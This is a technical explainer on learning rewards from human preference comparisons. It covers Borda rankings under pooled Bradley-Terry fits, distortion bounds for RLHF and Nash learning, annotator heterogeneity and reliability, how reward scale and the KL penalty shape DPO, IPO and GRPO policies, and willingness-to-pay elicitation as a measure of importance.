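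### What the pooled fit measures

With unlimited data, the fitted rewards rank responses by their normalized Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. If A, B and C are equally common, A wins 69.5% of its comparisons with the other two, B 60.0% and C 20.6%, so A ranks first. But B has the highest average reward, at 2.0, compared with 1.6 for A and 0 for C.

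As in Xing's example, the ranking also depends on which responses developers compare. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the annotators give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, and it ranks first in the pooled fit when the third response makes up 2% of the sample. When that share rises to 4%, the first response ranks above it.

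To see how often this could matter, the researchers estimated rewards for political groups from their answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. The estimates assume a choice model and identical rewards within each group, so these figures are only a rough guide to preference data.

Saying that B is better on average assumes that reward gaps are comparable between people. Each person's gap is measured relative to the noise in their answers, so a gap of 6 may reflect consistent answers rather than a strong preference. If the minority's noise were a sixth as large as the majority's, its gap would be 1 on the majority's scale, and the average would favor A by 0.6. Comparisons can't show whether the noise differs in this way. Shirali and colleagues regard the average as the natural target,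 but describe the choice of how to combine people's rewards as a social and policy question.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds how much average utility can be lost when annotators disagree. In its model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where a larger $\beta$ means that choices follow utility more reliably. With unlimited comparisons, a training method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the best permitted policy's average utility to that of the policy the method produces, so the best possible distortion is 1.

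The example with A and B fits this scheme with $\beta = 6$. The minority has utility 1 for B and 0 for A, and the majority has 1/6 for A and 0 for B. The average utility is 0.133 for A and 0.2 for B, so the best achievable average is 1.5 times that of a policy that always gives A.

The researchers compare standard RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other permitted policy. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

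| Setting | Standard RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy may move freely from the starting model | Between about β and β²/4 for large β | About β/2 |
| Policy must stay close to the starting model | Grows at least exponentially with β, and can be unlimited | About β/2 |

The exact factor for Nash learning is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

or 3.01 for $\beta = 6$. No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per person. The proof uses a small minority that loves one response and a large majority that mildly prefers all the others, balanced so that every comparison splits evenly. The loved response has the highest average utility, but nothing in the answers distinguishes it.

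The Bradley-Terry assumption enters the proof as a limit on how far win rates can depart from utilities. The logistic curve is steepest at a gap of 0 and flattens toward a gap of 1. For $\beta = 6$, its slope at 0 is 1.5, and its average slope between 0 and 1 is 0.50. These two slopes give

$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \le 1.5\,U(x) - 0.50\,U(y),$$

where $U$ is average utility. The right-hand side is linear, so the inequality survives averaging over people with different tastes. A Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against the best policy, which makes the left-hand side at least 0. The best policy's utility is therefore at most 1.5/0.50, or about 3, times that of the Nash policy. If people never made errors, their choices would carry no information about the strength of their preferences, and the guarantee would disappear.

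RLHF's exponential distortion comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the policy can produce. Suppose 99% of people assign utility 1 to a popular response, 1/6 to a mild one and 0 to a niche one. The other 1% assign 1 to the niche response and 0 to the other two. With $\beta = 6$, the niche response beats the popular one 1.24% of the time, and the mild response beats it 1.16% of the time. If nearly all comparisons involve the popular response, the fitted reward ranks niche above mild. If the starting model almost never produces the popular response, a policy that must stay close to that model can produce little besides the other two. RLHF then favors the niche response, although the mild one has 16.5 times its average utility.

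These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can be when the compared responses come from the starting model, as they often do. Nash learning doesn't fix the example with A and B either. A wins 58.5% of comparisons, so both methods choose it.

### What knowing people's groups changes

Both methods give everyone the same policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the policy depend on groups that developers specify in advance, such as age bands or levels of expertise. A person may belong to several groups. The algorithm keeps a separate policy for each group, answers each person with a weighted mixture of the policies for that person's groups, and updates all of those policies after each comparison.

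With enough data, the result meets the bound of about $\beta/2$ for every group at once, using one comparison per person. Training Nash learning on the whole population guarantees this bound only for the population as a whole. If a group's members share a favorite response that the policy is free to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the example with A and B, putting the majority and the minority in separate groups would let each receive its favorite, raising average utility to 0.33, compared with 0.2 for the best single response. Groups unrelated to preferences would bring no improvement in the worst case.

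The researchers first tested the method on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Choosing coffees at random gave 1.12, so most of the advantage over Nash learning came from avoiding the harm that a single learned policy did to some groups. In a second test, which used AI-generated ratings of six answers to a question, the new method scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and random choice 1.74. Both tests treat ratings as utilities that are comparable between people.

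### Telling types of annotators apart

Developers often don't know the relevant groups and can't identify them from single comparisons by unlabeled annotators. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this using two equally large groups with opposite preferences. If half the annotators give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and the other half give them 0, 1 and 2, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if every annotator were indifferent among all three.

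Asking each person to pick a favorite from the three responses distinguishes these cases. The indifferent population picks each response 33.3% of the time. In the divided population, one half picks A 66.5% of the time and the other half 9.0%, which averages to 37.8%. C also gets 37.8%, and B, everyone's second choice, gets 24.5%.

Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem from economics for the general result that one choice per person among three or more responses is enough to recover the distribution of preferences, given unlimited people. The theorem requires that rewards be weighted sums of known features, that those features vary enough, and that people's tastes be unrelated to the responses they see. It also assumes each person's choices follow the Plackett-Luce rule. Near-copies among the responses break that rule, so they could be mistaken for disagreement between people.

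The researchers tested the idea on simulated people with three personality types, two of them opposites. Each person made one choice, and the algorithm estimated the types while training one policy per type. The table gives the percent accuracy for each type under the policy that suited it best.

| Training | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
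| Types estimated from pairs | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Types estimated from choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Types known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Choices among three options improved accuracy for the two opposed types, but it remained far below what is possible when the types are known. Accuracy fell slightly for the third type. A distribution that is identified with unlimited data can still be hard to estimate from a limited sample.

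Developers can also fit a separate reward for each person if each one answers enough varied comparisons, but the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward model. Asking the same person the same question twice reveals less but requires far fewer answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that lasting disagreement equals twice the difference between the rate at which two people contradict each other and the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier answer.

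In the divided population, two random people disagree about A and C half the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers only 21% of the time. In the indifferent population, both rates are 50%. The method assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgment. People who remember their first answer will repeat it, which makes lasting disagreement between people look larger than it is.

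An even split can also hide ties if people who see no difference have to choose anyway. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeating questions doesn't reveal these ties but letting people abstain does, so developers need both methods to distinguish noise, lasting disagreement and hidden ties. Their tests are simulations with 512 anonymous answers per question, far more than most preference datasets contain.

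Once developers know the types, they can recover the average reward. Shirali and colleagues have one person of each type judge every pair and train only on unanimous results. In the first example, a panel of five would have four people from the majority and one from the minority. Log-odds add across the panel, so the log-odds that a unanimous panel chose A are 4 × 1 − 6 = −2. Dividing by five gives −0.4, the correct average gap. But only about 0.6% of panels would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no loss that trains a policy directly from such panels can use the split decisions and still find the right policy. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards avoids discarding split decisions but requires more training.

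They also propose a less demanding correction, which uses pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people. It improved the policy in a simulation with three types of annotator, but on the 80–20 example it would move the fitted gap from 0.34 to 0.55, further from the true average of −0.4. The correction estimates the variance of the gaps from win rates, which barely change with the gap where the logistic curve is flat, so its estimate is about 1.6 instead of the true 7.8.

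### Carelessness or a minority view

Some disagreement comes from annotators who click at random or don't understand the task. Reliability models try to detect them from the comparisons themselves. In Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, annotator $s$ chooses A over B with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta_s(r_A - r_B)\big).$$

$\beta_s$ measures the reliability of an individual annotator, whereas the sensitivities in Xing's model belonged to pairs. It is 1 for an ideal annotator, 0 for one who answers at random and −1 for an "adversarial" one who reverses every preference. The algorithm alternates between updating the rewards and the reliabilities, and needs no test questions with known answers.

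The researchers tested the method on two crowdsourced datasets, one in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older and one in which 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. On faces, the method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for plain Bradley-Terry. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy questions, which left little to correct. On passages, the method scored 69.59% against Bradley-Terry's 68.04%, but an older reliability model, CrowdBT, did best with 70.02%. The method's advantage was much clearer when the researchers added artificial spammers to the face data. As spammers rose to 44.4% of workers, plain Bradley-Terry's rankings got much worse, while the new method remained among the best.

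Ages and reading levels have correct answers, so a worker who reverses them is wrong, but preferences often have no correct answer. Suppose 80% of annotators have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and 20% have 0, 1 and 2. The average gap between A and C is 1.2, and an ordinary pooled fit gives 0.99. A reliability model can fit the data perfectly with a gap of 2 by giving everyone in the minority a reliability of −1. It then counts each minority choice of C as evidence for A. Ruling out negative reliabilities would prevent this reversal, but the best fit for these annotators would then be a reliability of 0, which treats their choices as random.

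The comparisons also can't show which group is reliable. Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves all predictions unchanged, so the model needs an outside assumption, such as that most workers are honest. Repeating questions is a better test, because a random clicker contradicts an earlier answer half the time, while someone in this minority does so only 21% of the time when comparing A with C. Swapping the order of the responses the second time would also expose workers who always click on the same side.

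### Richer representations and pooled cycles

Pooling can also produce a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups firmly rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two-thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, a pattern that no single reward can express.

If a network's representation of the responses is coarse, the cycle may not appear in it. A reward model's excess loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of the pooled choices. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split this excess loss into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same. The *agreement cost* comes from pooled preferences that the representation preserves but no single reward can fit.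 A richer representation lowers the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost.

Suppose the representation records only whether a response cites a source, and A and C do while B doesn't. The representation then can't distinguish A from C, and the pooled preferences between responses with and without a source average out to an even split. A constant reward fits that split, so the agreement cost is zero and the whole excess loss, 0.057 per comparison, is embedding loss. If the representation distinguishes all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the cycle remains in the pooled preferences. The best single reward is still constant, and the excess loss is still 0.057, but all of it is now agreement cost.

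Dong and colleagues measured both parts of the loss on simulated data and on human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. The total loss was often lowest when the representation had an intermediate level of detail. If a richer representation keeps every distinction the coarser one made, as their theory assumes, the best possible fit can't get worse, because the model can ignore the new distinctions. The rise in loss at higher levels of detail must therefore come from something else, such as imperfect fitting, limits on the rewards, or richer representations that lose some of the earlier distinctions. Their decomposition gives a reason to expect diminishing returns from larger reward models when annotators disagree, but not a reason to prefer a coarse model.

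## What the scale of the reward does to the trained policy

Suppose a language model gives answers A, B and C equally often, and a developer samples four responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If A has the highest reward and C the lowest, the user receives A 80.2% of the time, B 18.5% and C 1.2%. These figures are the same whether the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, or 200, 1 and 0, or any other scores in the same order. Errors of scale within a prompt therefore can't affect best-of-n sampling. Only the number of samples determines how strongly it favors the best response.

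Policy training is different, because it weighs the reward against a penalty for changing the model.

### The penalty and the best policy

The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model at the start of training:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

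The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model behave identically, and large when the policy often gives responses that the reference model almost never gives. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 use it. Training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, so $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

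The best policy has a simple formula. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and combining the logarithms gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}.$$

If $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all responses, this equals $\log Z$ minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

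The divergence can't be negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. The table applies the formula to A, B and C with equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$.

| Rewards of A, B and C | Policy gives A | Policy gives B | Policy gives C | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.08 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.27 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.66 |
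| 12, 11, 10 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.27 |

Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the trained policy, because the extra factor cancels. So it doesn't matter that comparisons leave the level of a prompt's rewards undetermined. But doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

### A hidden setting of the penalty

If the annotators' noise is $k$ times as large as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the fitted rewards are the true ones divided by $k$, so the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/(k\beta)}$. The penalty then acts as if its strength were $k\beta$. The policy gives A 50.6% of the time with careless annotators ($k = 2$) and 86.7% of the time with careful ones ($k = 0.5$), although the true rewards and $\beta$ are the same in both cases.

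DPO's definition of reward comes from solving the formula for the best policy the other way round, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The last term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels out of the reward gap. In DPO, $\beta$ is inside the logistic function, so it sets both the strength of the penalty and how much noise the model assumes in the comparisons.

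Tuning $\beta$ corrects a reward scale that is wrong by the same factor on every prompt, but no single $\beta$ corrects a scale that differs between prompts. Suppose careful annotators judged the responses to one prompt and careless annotators judged those to another, and both prompts have responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy's divergence from the reference model is then about eight times as large on the first prompt as on the second (0.66 against 0.08), and its average true reward is 1.59. Dividing the same total divergence equally between the prompts would raise the average to 1.67.

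The reference model can make the scale decide which response is the most common. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the optimum in terms of log-odds:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model produces B ten times as often as A and $\beta = 1$, a fitted reward gap of 1 in A's favor still leaves B 3.7 times as common as A. A becomes the more common answer only if the gap exceeds 2.3.

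Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives in such cases. But Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that, with unlimited data, the two methods have the same optimum whenever a finite best-fitting reward exists. The formula behind DPO also holds when the best policy still favors the worse response.

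### When near-certain preferences defeat the penalty

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also object that if A always beats B, the Bradley-Terry gap is infinite, so the best policy under this objective never gives B, however large $\beta$ is. The penalty is already weak when preferences are close to certain, because the log-odds are so steep there.

Small samples make this worse. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and the preference then looks certain. With one answer per pair, every preference looks certain on its own.

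Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model protects against this because developers never fit it perfectly. Regularization or early stopping keeps its reward gaps finite, whereas DPO trains no separate reward model. The protection is arbitrary, though, because the length of reward-model training also implicitly changes the effective strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$ and equal reference probabilities, stopping at a gap of 5 gives odds of 148 to 1 for the better response, and stopping at 10 gives about 22,000 to 1.

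Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the win probability. A response's reward is its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. This is its Borda count, which is also how a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses. The reward can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. The table compares the two objectives for two responses with equal reference probabilities. It uses a strong penalty of $\beta = 5$ for the log-odds and sets IPO's penalty so that the two policies agree in the first row.

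| A's win rate against B | Policy gives A, log-odds | Policy gives A, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 99% | 71.5% | 60.4% |
| 99.9% | 79.9% | 60.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 60.7% |

In practice, IPO trains on comparisons with a squared-error loss,

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty. Each comparison has a finite target, so training can overshoot it and come back.

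Because of the bound, a larger difference in quality hardly changes the policy once annotators are nearly unanimous. IPO also controls only the ratio between responses that annotators compared. If they compared A with B and never saw C, the loss does not depend on how much probability the policy gives C. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses this gap to prove that the divergence from the reference model can be unlimited even when IPO fits its data perfectly. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) keeps the comparison model and changes the penalty instead, adding a chi-squared term that rises much faster than the KL divergence when a response becomes many times more likely than under the reference model.

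Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. In one, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. After training, the DPO policy always chose A, whatever the penalty strength, while the IPO policy stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong.

Another of the paper's results doesn't follow from the theory. Of four responses, the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth. The paper reports that DPO favors the first. If all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by total wins, which makes the fourth the highest. The reported result therefore probably comes from the sampling or the training.

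### Normalizing within a group

Many developers now rescale rewards during policy training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do rewards of 4, 2 and 0. This removes differences between prompts in the average and scale of their rewards, including differences in scale caused by annotator noise. It preserves the relative spacing of each prompt's rewards, so 2, 1.9 and 0 become 0.76, 0.65 and −1.41.

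The group size determines how much of the spacing between rewards remains. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with two responses, the normalized rewards are always +1 and −1, so only the order matters. In very large groups, GRPO divides each reward gap by the spread of rewards the current policy produces for that prompt. Without this division, the reward term is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

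*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines the group sizes in between. When the reward included a bonus for varied answers, the division moved the policy's final balance between two answers by up to 0.19. The effect didn't grow or shrink steadily with group size.

The division also removes real differences in importance between prompts. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22 as well, so a prompt whose responses barely differ affects the policy as much as one where the wrong answer is dangerous. If the small differences are errors of the reward model, the policy learns those errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the division because it amplifies noise in finely graded rewards.

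Rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one already share a scale across prompts, and dividing by their standard deviation introduces a distortion. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division weights each small gain in the success rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A gain on a problem that the policy solves 1% or 99% of the time counts about five times as much as the same gain at 50%.

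One of the schemes in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) divides by a single standard deviation for the whole batch. This removes a scale error common to all prompts but keeps differences in scale between prompts, whether they reflect importance or annotator noise. The rewards alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Why order alone can't settle trade-offs

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that developers should measure importance directly. They prove that no algorithm that learns only which response is better can always find the best available policy.

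The proof uses two policies and two prompts. For example, the first policy is better on a medical question and the second on a question of style. One developer cares more about the medical question and another more about style, but they agree on which response to each prompt is better. Their comparison data are therefore identical, so any algorithm selects the same policy for both developers, and that policy is wrong for one of them.

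The theorem assumes that a developer's preferences between policies are consistent enough to be represented by a sum of expected rewards over prompts. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that these rewards are unique except for one multiplier shared by all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt therefore doesn't change the preferences represented, but the rewards for all prompts must be in the same unit.

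Two conditions limit what this implies for RLHF. First, training must involve a trade-off between prompts. If it could produce a policy that gives the best response to every prompt, knowing the order of the responses to each prompt would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the loss ended higher than it began on 27% of them. They interpret these increases as trade-offs between prompts, but some could also come from overfitting or wrong labels.

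Second, the theorem assumes labels without noise. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same noise on every prompt, their choices determine the gaps, so two developers with different gaps would produce different data. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning the scale from noisy comparisons. Anyone arguing against Bradley-Terry has to argue that those gaps don't measure importance.

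### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators for their willingness to pay. An annotator picks the better response and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. The reward model is then trained by regression, with the stated amount as the target for the difference in reward between the two responses. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this finds the best policy if there is an amount for every pair and a dollar is always worth the same to the annotator.

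Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that stating an amount added 6–10% to the time per item. In one example with a high value of 6.34, the rejected response was just a spreadsheet error code. In another, with a low value of 0.13, both responses were accurate and differed mainly in tone.

A policy trained on willingness-to-pay amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a policy trained by DPO on choices alone. This shows that the amounts contain a learnable signal. It's weak evidence that they measure importance better than choices do, because the first policy was trained on the same quantity and the same kind of error that the test used. DPO's rewards are in units of choice noise, so even reward gaps perfectly proportional to the amounts would show an error if the amounts were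 in a different unit.

The downstream tests used DPO and a version of it trained on the amounts.

| Test | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the policy the annotator prefers (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
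| The same, only pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row reports the most direct test. Annotators judged two policies that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which policy they preferred overall. The difference is statistically significant, but it may be exaggerated because the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results.

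The next four rows fit the claim that training on the amounts shifts effort from style to substance, but they have no error bars. The penalty $\beta$ mattered more than the method. As it rose from 0.01 to 0.25, the share of preferred responses fell from 65% to 34% for training on amounts and from 50% to 34% for DPO.

In a simulation with labels from an existing reward model, training on exact reward gaps gave a 50% higher average reward than DPO. The DPO labels recorded only which response had the higher reward, without noise. A Bradley-Terry model can't learn the scale from such labels, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the methods compare on human choices.

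### Does Bradley-Terry measure the wrong thing?

Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of the same pair. It makes no assumption about how the true gaps vary from one pair to another, which depends on the responses in the dataset. One of Whitfill and Slocum's arguments against the model is therefore mistaken. They cite their finding that the stated amounts, across all pairs, had a more peaked distribution than the logistic, with thinner tails. If every pair had a true gap of 1, the amounts could all be equal while the choices followed the model exactly. Testing the noise assumption would take many judgments of each pair, and the training data have only one.

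A reward model generalizes across similar pairs, so it can estimate how often a response would win even when each pair is compared only once. This answers their other objection, that a single comparison isn't enough to determine that frequency.

Their best argument holds whatever the shape of the curve. Nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, just as nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious typo. The win rates are almost equal, so the reward gaps under Bradley-Terry are too, although the medical error matters far more. Collecting more data would not fix this. Win rates measure how reliably people can tell which response is better, and training a policy on them uses that reliability as a measure of importance. IPO has the same problem, since it uses the win rates directly.

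### Objections to money as the common scale

Willingness to pay depends on wealth. A rich annotator may offer ten times as much as a poor one for the same correction, so averaging their amounts would give the rich annotator ten times the influence. Whitfill and Slocum remove this difference by dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. This has the same drawback as standardizing ratings: if one annotator saw medical questions and another saw small talk, dividing would make the two sets look equally important.

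The annotators also never actually paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and actual payments were not very different. If everyone overstated by the same factor, the policy would not change once the developer adjusted $\beta$, but overstating only small improvements would distort the trade-offs. Surveys of this kind also have a known problem called scope insensitivity, in which people offer nearly the same amount for a small benefit as for a much larger one. This would compress the differences that the method is supposed to measure.

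An amount that an annotator states honestly may still measure the wrong person's interest. An annotator who doesn't have an illness must guess what the right answer is worth to someone who does. The amounts may also leave out harm to third parties, since a user who wants help with a scam would pay for better help. Whitfill and Slocum define the goal as the developer's preference between policies, so the annotators' amounts are only a proxy for it.

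The method can also work without money. For part of the dataset, the researchers set the value of one reference improvement to 1 and had annotators value the others relative to it. This avoids the problems of wealth and imaginary payments, but annotators can still disagree about how much the reference improvement is worth.
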